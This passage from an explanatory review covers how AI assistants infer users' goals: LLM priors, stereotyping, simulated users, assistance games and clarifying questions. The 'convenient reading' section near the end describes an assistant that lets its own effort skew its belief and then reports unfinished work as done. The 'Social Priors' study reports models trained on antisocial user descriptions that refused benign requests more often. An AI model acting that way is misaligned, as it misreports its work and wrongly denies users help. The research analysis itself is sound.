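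Describing goals in plain language can also produce duplicates. If a list contains "tea", "a cup of tea" and "soup", and each has the same weight, tea gets two thirds of the probability only because the model phrased it twice. Open-ended SIPS merges identical goals, which is easy when the goals are words spelled with blocks. Merging sentences is harder because it requires judging whether two phrasings mean the same thing. Some goals also include others, as "something hot to drink" includes "tea", so they are neither duplicates nor separate alternatives.

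### Whether a model's probabilities are a prior

A language model can easily produce a numerical prior. *LLM-Prior* (2025) describes a method that turns a verbal description into a probability distribution. When the description expressed certainty that a coin usually lands heads, the model produced a distribution with a mean of 0.9 and about as much weight as 20 tosses. If the next ten tosses gave only three heads, an observer with this prior would estimate the chance of heads at 0.70. An observer with the flat prior that the model produced for "no information" would estimate 0.33. Both observers would be applying Bayes' rule correctly, and their estimates would differ because the model was given different descriptions of the coin.

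*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked language models for explicit probabilities over travellers' destinations, then tested whether the answers were reproducible and structurally consistent. A model could pass both tests and still be wrong about where people want to go.

Models can also be more certain than people, and their answers can vary less. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models estimated the probability that the man in a scenario was the pilot.

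| | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77–78% | 14–16 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 6–7 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93% | 4 points |

Claude's average corresponds to odds of about 14 to 1, and people's to about 3.4 to 1. Claude would therefore need roughly four times as strong evidence to reach even odds. Its estimate might be closer to the true proportion of pilots who are men, but an assistant that serves millions of people would apply nearly the same strong assumption to all of them. (How such assumptions affect individual users is the subject of the next section.)

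A strong prior does less harm if the model updates it properly. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) by giving models a list of possible goals and some actions from an agent's plan. They compared the models with a conventional method that counts how many of each goal's necessary steps have already appeared. The table shows how often the true goal was among those ranked first.

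| Method | 10% of actions seen | All actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| Counting necessary steps | 45% | 99% |

GPT-4o barely improved when given ten times as much evidence. In terms of tempering, it behaved almost as if it had raised the likelihood to the power of zero. GPT-OSS, a small, downloadable model, looks better than it was in the figures for 10% because it often rated several goals as equally likely, nearly five on average. But it narrowed them down as it saw more actions. It also generated about six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, so longer reasoning may explain part of its advantage. All the models had to give their scores before explaining them, and Gusmão and colleagues suggest that explaining first might help.

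The models also attended less to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour whichever came first. The order of a list isn't evidence of what an agent wants, so scores that depend on it can't be a coherent prior over goals.

Counting a language model's prior twice can distort the probabilities of goals, even if the model's own probabilities are good. If a programmer asks the model how likely each goal is given the conversation, the answer already includes its prior. Multiplying that answer by the model's prior again squares the prior, which in the kitchen example would raise the snack from 60% to 78% before the friend had done anything. To avoid this, the programmer has to instead ask how likely the person's words or actions would be under each goal, as CLIPS does.

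Developers can measure a language model's assumptions. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) works backwards from a model's answers to the prior that would explain them, much as an observer works backwards from actions to a goal. This method estimates the prior the model behaves as if it had, but doesn't test whether that prior suits the people using an assistant. For example, people write far more about weddings than about resetting a password, but an assistant may get many more requests about passwords. Word frequencies had the same weakness in the block task. A language model's probabilities are a reasonable first guess when nothing better is available, but a developer should check them against what users turn out to want.

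## How readings of a person become stereotyped

A stereotyped reading is an inference that follows what is typical of a group or situation further than the evidence about the individual allows. Suppose someone who mentions being 80 asks an assistant for help with a new laptop. The assistant guesses that they want to make video calls, which may be a sensible first guess. The reading becomes stereotyped if the person then asks about compilers and the assistant keeps steering them towards video calls. This can happen for several reasons:

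- The assistant gives too little weight to what this person has said and done.
- Its prior exaggerates how many 80-year-olds want video calls.
- Programming never comes up as a candidate goal.
- Programming comes up, but the assistant drops it early in favour of likelier goals.

The person gets the same unhelpful answer each time, but the remedies differ.

### How much evidence it takes to overturn a prior

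Suppose video calls start with odds of 99 to 1 over programming, and each observation favours programming by 3 to 1. After four observations, the combined evidence favours programming by 81 to 1, so video calls are still slightly more likely. A fifth observation raises that to 243 to 1, which makes programming more likely.

An observer who gives each observation half its proper weight, by raising the likelihood ratio of 3 to the power of 1/2, would need nine observations. An observer whose prior odds are 99 to 1 when the true odds are 4 to 1 needs five observations when two should be enough. Both are stereotyping, whereas an observer who has accurate odds and takes full account of the evidence is not, although they will still misread most programmers at first.

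Flattening the prior lets an observer recognise an atypical goal from fewer observations, but it also causes more errors about typical people, because real evidence is sometimes misleading. Suppose someone who wants to program does something that suggests programming 75% of the time, and someone who wants video calls does so 25% of the time. Each observation then favours one goal or the other by 3 to 1. If the observer flattens prior odds of 99 to 1 by taking their fourth root, the odds become about 3.2 to 1, and two observations that favour the less common goal are enough to outweigh them.

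| | Prior odds of 99 to 1 | Prior odds of 3.2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| After two observations: typical people misread | 0% | 6% |
| After two observations: programmers recognised | 0% | 56% |
| After five observations: typical people misread | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| After five observations: programmers recognised | 24% | 63% |

If 99 people in 100 really do want video calls, flattening increases total errors from 1 to 6.6 per 100 people after two observations, and from 0.9 to 1.9 after five. It reduces the total only if programmers are more common than the prior implies. They would have to make up more than 10% of people in the two-observation case, or more than 3.6% in the five-observation case.

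The total number of errors also doesn't show who is misread. With the 99 to 1 prior, the assistant misreads every programmer after two observations, and every other assistant that shares the prior is likely to misread the same people. Whether a developer should accept more errors overall to avoid this depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the developer knows the true odds, correcting an exaggerated prior is better than flattening all priors by the same amount.

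Learning about each person separately, with the layered priors described earlier, avoids some of this trade-off, but it doesn't help with a first request.

### Stereotypes as base rates

Psychologists define stereotypes in much the same terms as priors. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* defines a stereotype as people's beliefs and expectations about the probable behaviour, features and traits of a social category. Under this definition, the beliefs need not be false or hostile. They help people make sense of a complicated social world quickly, but they also simplify it.

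The statistical case for using such beliefs is that an accurate base rate is evidence, so ignoring it makes guesses worse on average. *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2018) gives the example of a man and a woman who have each performed surgery. Nurses can perform some kinds of surgery, and more doctors are men than women, so by Bayes' rule the man is more likely to be a doctor.

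As an invented example, suppose that one of the two is a doctor and the other a nurse, and that in such pairs the man is the doctor 80% of the time. A doctor is ten times as likely as a nurse to have performed this operation. If the man performed it, the odds that he is the doctor are 40 to 1, or 98%. If the woman did, the odds that she is the doctor are 2.5 to 1, or 71%. With an operation that doctors are 1,000 times as likely to perform, both figures exceed 99%, so the base rate matters much less when the evidence about the individual is strong.

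Most people reject the unequal answer when someone else gives it. Of 199 participants, 93% said that the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. They rated a person who said the man was more likely to be a doctor an average of 2.3 out of 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence. In another study, participants could share 30 cents with this person and gave an average of 4 cents, compared with 10 for someone who gave the equal answer. But when Cao and colleagues told people about only the man or only the woman and asked how likely that person was to be a doctor, the answers differed as Bayes' rule predicts. People also objected much less when the jobs were butcher, firefighter and construction worker, so they don't seem to reject group statistics on principle.

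The defence of base rates applies only to accurate ones, and even an accurate base rate can become irrelevant. If age matters only because fewer older people program, it doesn't help predict whether someone wants a compiler once the assistant knows they are a programmer. An assistant that still lowers the probability because of the person's age is counting the effect of age twice.

People can also give base rates too little weight. In a well-known problem, participants read a description of someone drawn from a group of lawyers and engineers, then judge which profession the person belongs to. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* recounts that people went by the description and apparently ignored how many lawyers and engineers were in the group. They did this much less when they saw the random draw or made it themselves. The description matched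 the stereotype of one profession, so people neglected one base rate because they relied on a stereotype.

Information about an individual reliably displaces stereotypes in people's stated judgments. The evidence is mixed for implicit judgments, which researchers measure indirectly, for example by how quickly people sort words and pictures together. Rubinstein, Jussim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects*, review studies in which individual information removed the effect of the group, and others in which some or nearly all of it remained. The effect shrinks as the information becomes more diagnostic, and grows when people can see cues to group membership. In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, people's explicit beliefs followed the facts they had learned about two individuals,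 but their implicit beliefs kept following gender stereotypes that the facts contradicted.

This suggests testing what an assistant does as well as what it says. It might correctly describe a user as a programmer and still give them the simplest possible instructions.

### Models trained to expect bad motives

A prior about users can come from text that describes other users. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Social Priors* by training copies of the same language model, Qwen3-32B, on different accounts of why people use AI. They began with 1,625 realistic combinations of a field, a user's role and a task. Another model used these to write four matched collections of about 12,400 training documents each, including news articles, policy briefs and forum threads.

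The collections cover the same tasks but give users different motives. In one set of four policy briefs, researchers use AI to review scientific literature to share findings with the public, to advance their own careers, simply to finish the review, or to mislead funders by leaving out contrary evidence. The experimenters trained three copies of the model on each collection. The "antisocial" models are the copies trained on the last kind of document, which describes antisocial users but contains no instruction to be suspicious of anyone.

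The researchers then gave the models 300 requests for personal advice. Before replying, each model had to describe its three strongest theories about the person asking. The antisocial models used words about manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining advantage over others for 36% of the requests, while no other model did so for more than 8%.

One user was tired of doing favours for their husband and wondered whether they had to help him negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model described the user as feeling unappreciated and wanting balance. An antisocial model described the user as using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage". The researchers chose the list of words themselves and call this analysis exploratory, but the result was similar in a second model family, with 40% for the antisocial models and 2–7% for the rest.

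Another test used 300 tasks, each written in three versions, with a benign, an ambiguous or a malicious purpose. Given no information about the user, the antisocial models attributed bad intent to 78% of the benign requests and 99% of the ambiguous ones. The highest figures for any other model were 2% and 23%.

To see whether evidence about the individual would correct this, Kumar and colleagues showed the models five earlier requests from the same fictional user, with either a helpful or an exploitative history. For example, a college instructor had asked either for a lesson outline suited to students with different levels of preparation or for one that would give one class an edge over neighbouring ones. The table shows how much more often models attributed bad intent to ambiguous requests after an exploitative history than after a helpful one.

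| Model | Difference made by the user's history |
|---|---|
| Original | 9 percentage points |
| Trained on the three other kinds of motive | 26–29 percentage points |
| Antisocial | 0 percentage points |

The zero is partly a ceiling effect, because a figure of 99% can hardly rise. But a helpful history could have lowered the figure, and it evidently made almost no difference. A real change in a model's odds can also be too small to see near the ceiling, since a rise from 99.5% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by five but adds less than half a percentage point. The models may therefore have learned something from the history, though not enough to change how they read an ambiguous request.

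The group label affected how much the antisocial models trusted a player, even when the individual evidence was the same. In a trust game, the model could send up to $10 to another player, who received triple the amount sent and could return some of it. When the other player had a record of ten generous exchanges, the antisocial models sent $7.30 if the player was described only as a person and $3.70 if described as a user of AI assistants. The models trained on helpful motives sent about $8.60 in both cases. Both kinds of model predicted similar returns from the AI user, so low predicted returns don't fully explain the difference.

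Suspicion didn't make the models safer. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (direct help), the antisocial models scored lower than the original model on benign requests (0.79 against 0.87) and much higher on malicious ones (0.27 against 0.03). A favourable prior also has problems, since the models trained on helpful motives still sent $4.30 to a person with a record of ten exploitative exchanges.

This is strong evidence that descriptions of users in general can change how a model interprets a particular user. When antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text, the models endorsed the documents' account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. But the documents were deliberately one-sided, the requests came from test sets rather than real users, and the experiments used only two mid-sized models.

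### Eliciting a model's prior by repeated prompting

Developers can't correct an exaggerated prior unless they know what it is, and asking a model directly may not reveal it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use with people. For coins, it works as follows:

1. Tell the model how many of ten tosses came up heads, and ask it to predict the results of further tosses.
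2. Simulate ten new tosses of a coin that comes up heads as often as the model predicted.
3. Show the model the new result in a fresh prompt, and repeat.

Each prompt contains only the latest ten tosses, so the original data gradually lose their influence, while the prior affects every answer. Suppose a model's prior averages 40% heads and counts for as much as ten tosses. If the chain starts at 90% heads, the average estimate falls to 65%, then about 53%, then 46%, and so on towards 40%. Over many chains, the spread of the answers should also come to match the spread of the prior.

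That result assumes that the model samples its answers in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If it always gives its best estimate instead, the answers can cluster more tightly than the prior does. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to identify which of the two a model does.

Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's answers about coins ended up mostly near 0% or 100%, as people's do. A similar prior about preferences would encourage stereotyping, because a few people making the same choice would suggest that nearly everyone in their group would make it too.

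In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) applied the method to 20 models, using the same kind of trust game. The models predicted what fraction of the money the recipient would return. GPT-4.1's prior was closest to the results of experiments with people, so the researchers used that model to test different descriptions of the sender. Its average prediction ranged from 30% to 45%, depending on the description.

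Two stereotypes, warmth and competence, explained much of this variation. For a sender described as neither warm nor competent, GPT-4.1 predicted a return of 18%. Warmth alone raised this to about 35%, competence alone to only 20%, and both together to 45%. A formula based on these four cases accounted for 81% of the variation across a set of public figures and occupations. GPT-4.1 also rated the warmth and competence of those people, so the result shows that its judgments are consistent with each other, not that they are accurate.

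Training can also make a prior more extreme over time. *Model collapse* is the gradual loss of variety when models learn from text that other models produced. Zhu and Griffiths note that these models forget improbable events. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a proof that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's biases if the model learns from its prompts roughly according to Bayes' rule. For example, if each round raised the odds to the power of 1.5, a typical goal initially favoured by 4 to 1 would be favoured by more than 100 to 1 after three rounds.

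### Simulated users who behave like assistants

Developers often test assistants on simulated users, which are language models told to play a person. If these users are less varied than real ones, an assistant can do well without being tested on the kinds of people it is most likely to misread.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulators were too cooperative and too much alike. They gave all the relevant information early, showed little real uncertainty and rarely objected when the assistant made a mistake. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. Assistants also succeeded more often with simulated users than with people.

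The participants were playing customers with assigned goals. They could be vague about their goals, but they didn't have to work out what they wanted, so the study may understate how unclear real requests are.

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside a model. They had it reflect on 720 conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They averaged the difference in its internal activity to get a "user" direction, which they could add during text generation to make the model behave more like a user. The table shows the effect on a simulated student in maths tutoring sessions.

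| Messages that show | Real students | Simulator | Simulator with a strong push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 34% | 39% | 57% |
| Misunderstanding | 22% | 4% | 19% |
| A mistake | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| A clarifying question | 37% | 75% | 73% |

The push made the simulator misunderstand almost as often as real students do, but it also produced far too much doubt and too many mistakes. When the simulator had a profile of a particular student to imitate, a strong push made it less like that student. Correcting a model's general picture of users can therefore replace one stereotype, the cooperative user, with another, the confused user.

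### Leaving room for goals that nobody listed

If programming is missing from the assistant's list, it has a probability of zero, and neither flattening the distribution nor any number of questions about compilers will change that. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* defines one distribution as absolutely continuous with respect to another if it gives zero probability to everything that the other does. A posterior is always absolutely continuous with respect to its prior.

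An observer can instead reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose the laptop assistant lists video calls, email and photos as possible goals and reserves 5% for "something else". If each thing the person does is five times as probable under "something else" as under any listed goal, the reserved probability rises to 21% after one observation, 57% after two and 87% after three. The assistant still doesn't know what the person wants, but it has good reason to stop offering video calls and consider goals that aren't on its list.

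It is hard to say how likely an action is under a goal that nobody has named. One option is to assume that someone with an unlisted goal is equally likely to take any available action. With ten possible actions, each has a probability of 0.1, five times the 0.02 that a listed goal might give an unusual action. This works when the person does something that no listed goal explains. If the missing goal resembles a listed one, the observations will seem to confirm the listed goal, and the probability reserved for unlisted goals will shrink. The robot arm could similarly mistake a reach toward the sugar for one toward the mug. Reserving too much probability would also make the assistant hesitate over ordinary requests.

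Language models differ in how readily they answer "unknown" when they don't have enough information. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* reports on three small models that answered questions about people where the correct answer was "unknown". On a standard measure, one of them was about equally biased in questions about disability and religion. For disability, it gave little probability to "unknown" and a good deal to both the stereotyped answer and its opposite. For religion, it gave most of the probability to "unknown", and the rest leaned towards the stereotype. Flattening could correct the lean towards the stereotype, but a model that guesses too readily needs to give more probability to "unknown".

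### Keeping unlikely goals long enough to test them

An observer may know about the right goal and still never test it. Suppose the assistant can keep only ten guesses and draws them from a prior that favors video calls 99 to 1. The chance that all ten guesses are video calls is 90%. If it draws them from the flattened prior instead, the chance falls to 6%.

The assistant can do this without believing the flattened prior. As in open-ended SIPS, it can divide each guess's weight by the probability of proposing that guess, which restores the odds of 99 to 1 on average. Programming is included among the guesses but keeps its low starting probability, so the assistant avoids the extra errors about typical people that a flatter prior causes. However, it has to spend computation on goals that usually turn out to be wrong.

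Resampling too early would usually discard the programming guesses, because their weights are still low. The assistant could wait for a few observations before resampling, or set aside one or two places for unlikely goals.

Using several sources of proposals may also help, if they have different gaps. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some kinds of real behaviour and produced others that real users did not show. Pairing simulators with complementary behaviour brought them closer to real users. The same approach might work for proposing goals, but two models trained on much the same text may miss the same people.

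## Acting, asking and the pull of the convenient reading

An assistant that has a posterior over someone's goals still has to decide what to do. It can act on its best guess, take an action that suits several goals, ask a question or wait. The best choice depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. The assistant can also go wrong at this stage by favouring whichever goal is easiest or most rewarding to serve.

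### Deciding with the whole posterior

In an assistance game, where only the person knows the goal, the person and the helper receive the same reward:

R(state, person's action, helper's action; goal)

The helper knows only the prior and what has happened so far. Because the reward depends on the person's real goal, the helper gains nothing by serving a different one, and it has a reason to find out more when a mistake would be costly. To compare its options, it averages over every goal:

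value of an action = sum over goals of P(goal | evidence) × value of the action under that goal

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a banking chatbot to pay their rent. They expect it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, it pays immediately from their current account, which triggers overdraft fees they can't cover.

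Suppose the chatbot gives "pay now" a probability of 0.7 and "pay later by card" 0.3. Doing what the person wants is worth 1, doing the other thing is worth -10, and asking a question subtracts 0.5 for the time and annoyance. If the person always answers correctly, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 | −2.3 |
| Pay later by card | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 10 | −6.7 |
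| Do nothing | | 0 |
| Ask, then act | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |

The chatbot's best guess is probably right, but acting on it is worse than doing nothing. If the likelier reading has probability p, acting on it is worth 11p − 10, which is more than 0.5 only when p is above about 95%. If a mistake were worth −1 instead of −10, the chatbot would need to be only 75% sure.

A helper that considers only its top guess can also miss a good compromise. The chatbot could prepare the payment and leave the person to confirm the date and account. If that were worth 0.6 under either reading, it would be the best option in the example, even though it is not the best option under either reading alone.

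Asking is less attractive if the answers are unreliable. Suppose the person misunderstands the question and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If they answer "now", the probability of that reading rises to 95%, which makes paying worth 0.5. The probability of the other reading rises to only 79% after an answer of "later", so the chatbot should still do nothing. The person will say "now" 66% of the time, so the answer is worth 0.33 on average, which is less than the question costs.

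### Building a house without seeing the plans

Finding the best strategy for an assistance game is usually very hard, because the helper has to plan for everything it might learn later. Earlier studies therefore used small worlds with few goals, such as the four gems in the CLIPS puzzles. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger game based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks.

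The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. They build together in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each space can be empty or hold one of nine types of block. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and a mistake loses 1. The researchers put the number of possible goals at over 10^400. The houses came from an earlier project that asked people to build any house they liked. The researchers shrank some of the larger ones to fit and set some houses aside for testing.

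The prior is concentrated on a small fraction of the 10^400 possibilities, because most arrangements of blocks look nothing like a house. The assistant learns from the training examples what houses tend to look like.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Laidlaw and colleagues think it failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Early in training, the easiest thing to learn was that placing blocks tends to lose points, so it built little or nothing.

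AssistanceZero separates the two problems. A neural network predicts the person's next action and estimates how likely each type of block is to belong in each space of the grid. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. It averages the reward over all possible houses instead of assuming that the most likely one is correct.

Averaging over 10^400 houses is feasible because the reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs in that space. If a wooden block has a probability of 0.8 there, placing one has an expected immediate reward of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. The assistant can therefore dig the foundations while it is still unsure about the roof. Placing a block also has a positive expected reward whenever the assistant is more than 50% sure of it, because a mistake loses no more than a success gains. Many everyday goals can't be divided into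 independent parts like this. For example, a hotel booking may be worthless if the train ticket is for a different city.

The researchers also needed a simulated person for the assistant to help during training. They tried two that only pursued reward, one of which approximates the exponential rule. After three minutes, these two simulated people had finished about 80% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. They also predicted people's next actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The simulated person used in the main tests combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

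The table compares AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. The first two columns of results come from tests with the simulated person, and the last gives average ratings out of 5 from 16 real participants.

| Assistant | Share of house it built | Actions the simulated person took | Helpfulness to real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 3% | 241 | 1.7 |
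| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

The study shows that an assistant can help with an enormous number of possible goals if the goals divide into parts and the assistant has good examples to learn from. But the study had only 16 participants, they had an exact blueprint to follow, and the assistant could not ask them anything in words.

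### When help makes more work

A helper that makes many small mistakes can be worse than no helper, even if each mistake is as easy to undo as removing a misplaced block. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) tested household robots that fetch and move objects without being told to, using two kinds of simulated user. One followed a fixed routine and collected objects from wherever the robot had left them. The other was a language model that could accept a robot's action, undo it or move the object somewhere else.

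The table shows how many of the user's actions each robot saved, minus the extra actions needed to undo its mistakes. The figures are percentages of the actions the user would have taken alone.

| Robot | User with a fixed routine | User who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, prompted directly | +19.5% | −174.5% |
| GAP, the researchers' method | +30.8% | +17.7% |
| Robot that knows the future | +51.3% | +44.4% |

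The directly prompted language model looked useful only when the user could not object. GAP tracks possible goals with a particle filter. It acts only when its confidence in an action is above a threshold, and for a while it avoids repeating a placement the user has just rejected. Real people may be more or less tolerant than the simulated user, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap between the two columns is a good reason to test assistants on users who can respond to mistakes.

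### Learning which questions to ask

A question is useful only if the answer might change what the assistant does. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, express this as:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

In the rent example, the best action now is to do nothing, which is worth 0, and the best action after a reliable answer is worth 1, so the question is worth asking if asking it reduces the value by less than 1. M R and colleagues describe someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. The table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

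The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to ask better questions about pictures:

1. Take a very detailed description of a photograph and split it into separate details.
2. Hide between 1 and 15 of the details, and turn the rest into an ordinary request.
3. Let the model question a simulated user, who knows the full description but answers only what it asks.
4. Have the model write its own description, and reward it for the share of hidden details that it recovered.

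When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. Without questions, training made almost no difference (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so the model had learned to ask better questions rather than guess better.

The model was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it asked fewer and recovered less. This is unsurprising, because the model never chose the number of questions during training, and the reward didn't subtract anything for the user's time. It therefore had no chance to learn how to weigh the benefit of another question against the time it would take the user to answer.

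The researchers then tested the model on 76 people, who each tried to recreate six pictures. The assistant asked questions until they chose to stop or reached 15 questions.

| Average per picture | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the full description | 0.018 | 0.035 |

The questions and answers were longer after training, so people read and wrote more per exchange. The final descriptions and images improved slightly but consistently across several measures. Participants could see the target picture throughout, which made the questions easier to answer than they would be for someone who hadn't decided what they wanted.

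Asking about details can also reveal a goal missing from the assistant's list, if the question is open enough. "Do you want to pay now or later?" would not help someone who wanted to dispute the rent.

### Letting actions answer the question

A helper can sometimes learn about a person's goal without asking in words. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) look for what they call critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things next. Making pancakes and making muffins both start with mixing batter, so watching someone mix reveals little. If a robot helps finish the batter sooner, it can then see whether the person reaches for a pan or a muffin tin.

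Their robot looks several steps ahead and chooses actions that balance progress on the task with what it expects to learn. In a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals, they report that it identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods. The robot started with a complete list of goals and equal priors, so the method doesn't solve the problem of an overlong or incomplete list.

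The person can also make their actions more informative. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a game in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already in place. The person adds one more, and then the robot does. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot gives shape A a prior of 0.2, and the person wants A. They put a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that people ignore how it will respond. It reasons that someone who wants A would always start at the side, while someone who wants B would do so half the time:

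P(A | side) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top would not have helped, because only B has a block there. The person has no way to get shape A. The same happens whenever the prior for A is below 1/3, no matter how rational the robot assumes the person is.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person anticipates how a literal robot would respond. Someone who wants B could start on top or at the side, but they should start on top because that removes all doubt, while starting at the side leaves some risk of a mistake. A block at the side therefore signals A, and a robot that reasons this way becomes certain of A as soon as it sees one there. People who want B lose nothing by avoiding the side, because starting on top is just as good a way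 to build it.

The conclusion is weaker if people don't always choose their best action. With the robot's own rationality parameter set to 1, the same formulas give A a probability of about 71% if the person's parameter is 5, but about 42% if it is 2, in which case the robot would still build the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategy when two conditions hold. The best actions for each goal must not be the best for any other goal, and using them as signals must carry no penalty. Their algorithm checks these conditions in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of actions available to the person and the robot.

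A single action can identify a goal only if there are at least as many distinguishable actions as goals, which is a severe limit when goals are compositional. The Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and 10^400 goals, so no single action could identify a house. A sentence can distinguish many more goals than a block can, which is one reason people usually explain complicated requests in words.

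The method also depends on people reasoning as the robot expects. The researchers tested it only by calculation, not with people. Suppose 80% of people want B, and everyone chooses at random where to start. The literal robot builds the wrong shape for the 20% who want A. The new robot builds the right shape for them, but the wrong one for half of those who want B, or 40% of everyone. It makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than half of the people who want B deliberately start on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this kind of objection that their robot at least gives people a way to get what they want, whatever it believed beforehand.

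### How effort can distort a belief

A convenient reading is an inference that favours a goal because that goal is easy or rewarding for the assistant to serve. Suppose someone sends a report with the message "please fix the numbers". They might want the assistant to tidy the formatting, which takes a minute, or to recalculate everything from the original data, which takes hours. After considering all the evidence, the assistant gives formatting a probability of 0.3 and recalculation 0.7.

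An assistant that let effort affect its belief might in effect calculate:

distorted P(goal) ∝ P(goal | evidence) × exp(−effort)

If recalculation takes 4 more units of effort, its weight falls from 0.7 to about 0.013, and the probability of formatting rises to 96%. With the stakes in the rent example, that is high enough for the assistant to act without asking, even though nothing the person did made formatting more likely.

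The effort a task takes can still be a good reason for the assistant to do less. Computation costs money, and a person may not want to wait several hours. But these considerations should affect the assistant's choice of action, not its belief about what the person wants. An assistant that keeps the two separate could tidy up the formatting, say that it has not checked the calculations, and offer to check them. An assistant with a distorted belief would report that it had finished, and would interpret the person's next message in light of the wrong goal.

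Patel and Chernova's model of household robots separates the two kinds of cost:

- The person maximises the value of the goals completed, minus their own costs.
- The robot maximises the same value, minus the person's costs and its own.

The first line leaves out the robot's costs, so they can't explain what the person does. But the person's own costs belong in the likelihood, because they affect what the person does and says. Someone typing on a phone may leave out details they care about, so a short message is weak evidence that they don't care. Someone who types three paragraphs about the shade of blue in a chart probably cares a lot about it.

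### When people choose requests that suit the assistant

The assistant's abilities can affect the likelihood if the person knows about them. Suppose someone asks an assistant that can't make bookings to "sort out my trip". They may want an itinerary or booked flights, but someone who knows the assistant's limits would be unlikely to ask it for bookings.

Suppose the two goals have equal priors, and a person who wants an itinerary would make this request with probability 0.5. A person who wants bookings would also make it with probability 0.5 if they don't know about the limits, but with probability 0.05 if they do.

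| What users know | Probability that the person wants bookings |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the limits | 50% |
| 60% know the limits | 32% |
| Everybody knows the limits | 9% |

In the last row, the convenient reading is correct because people chose their requests with the assistant in mind. The person in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's game similarly chooses an action based on how the robot will respond.

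An assistant should interpret a request in light of what the person believes about the assistant, which may be wrong. Sikes and Sreedharan focus on requests that go wrong because of such mistaken beliefs, as when the bank customer assumed that the chatbot would pay by card. An assistant that treats every request as a well-informed choice will misread these people. When interpreting a request, an assistant should also ignore resource use that users can't know about, such as how much computation a task requires.

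Even a well-informed request may not reflect the person's whole goal. Someone who has learned that an assistant is bad at long documents might ask for a summary of one chapter when they would prefer one of the whole book. The assistant should summarize the chapter but shouldn't conclude that the person has no interest in the rest. If it did, it would mistake requests that people had scaled back because of its earlier failures for evidence that they want very little.

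### Models that detect a wish and ignore it

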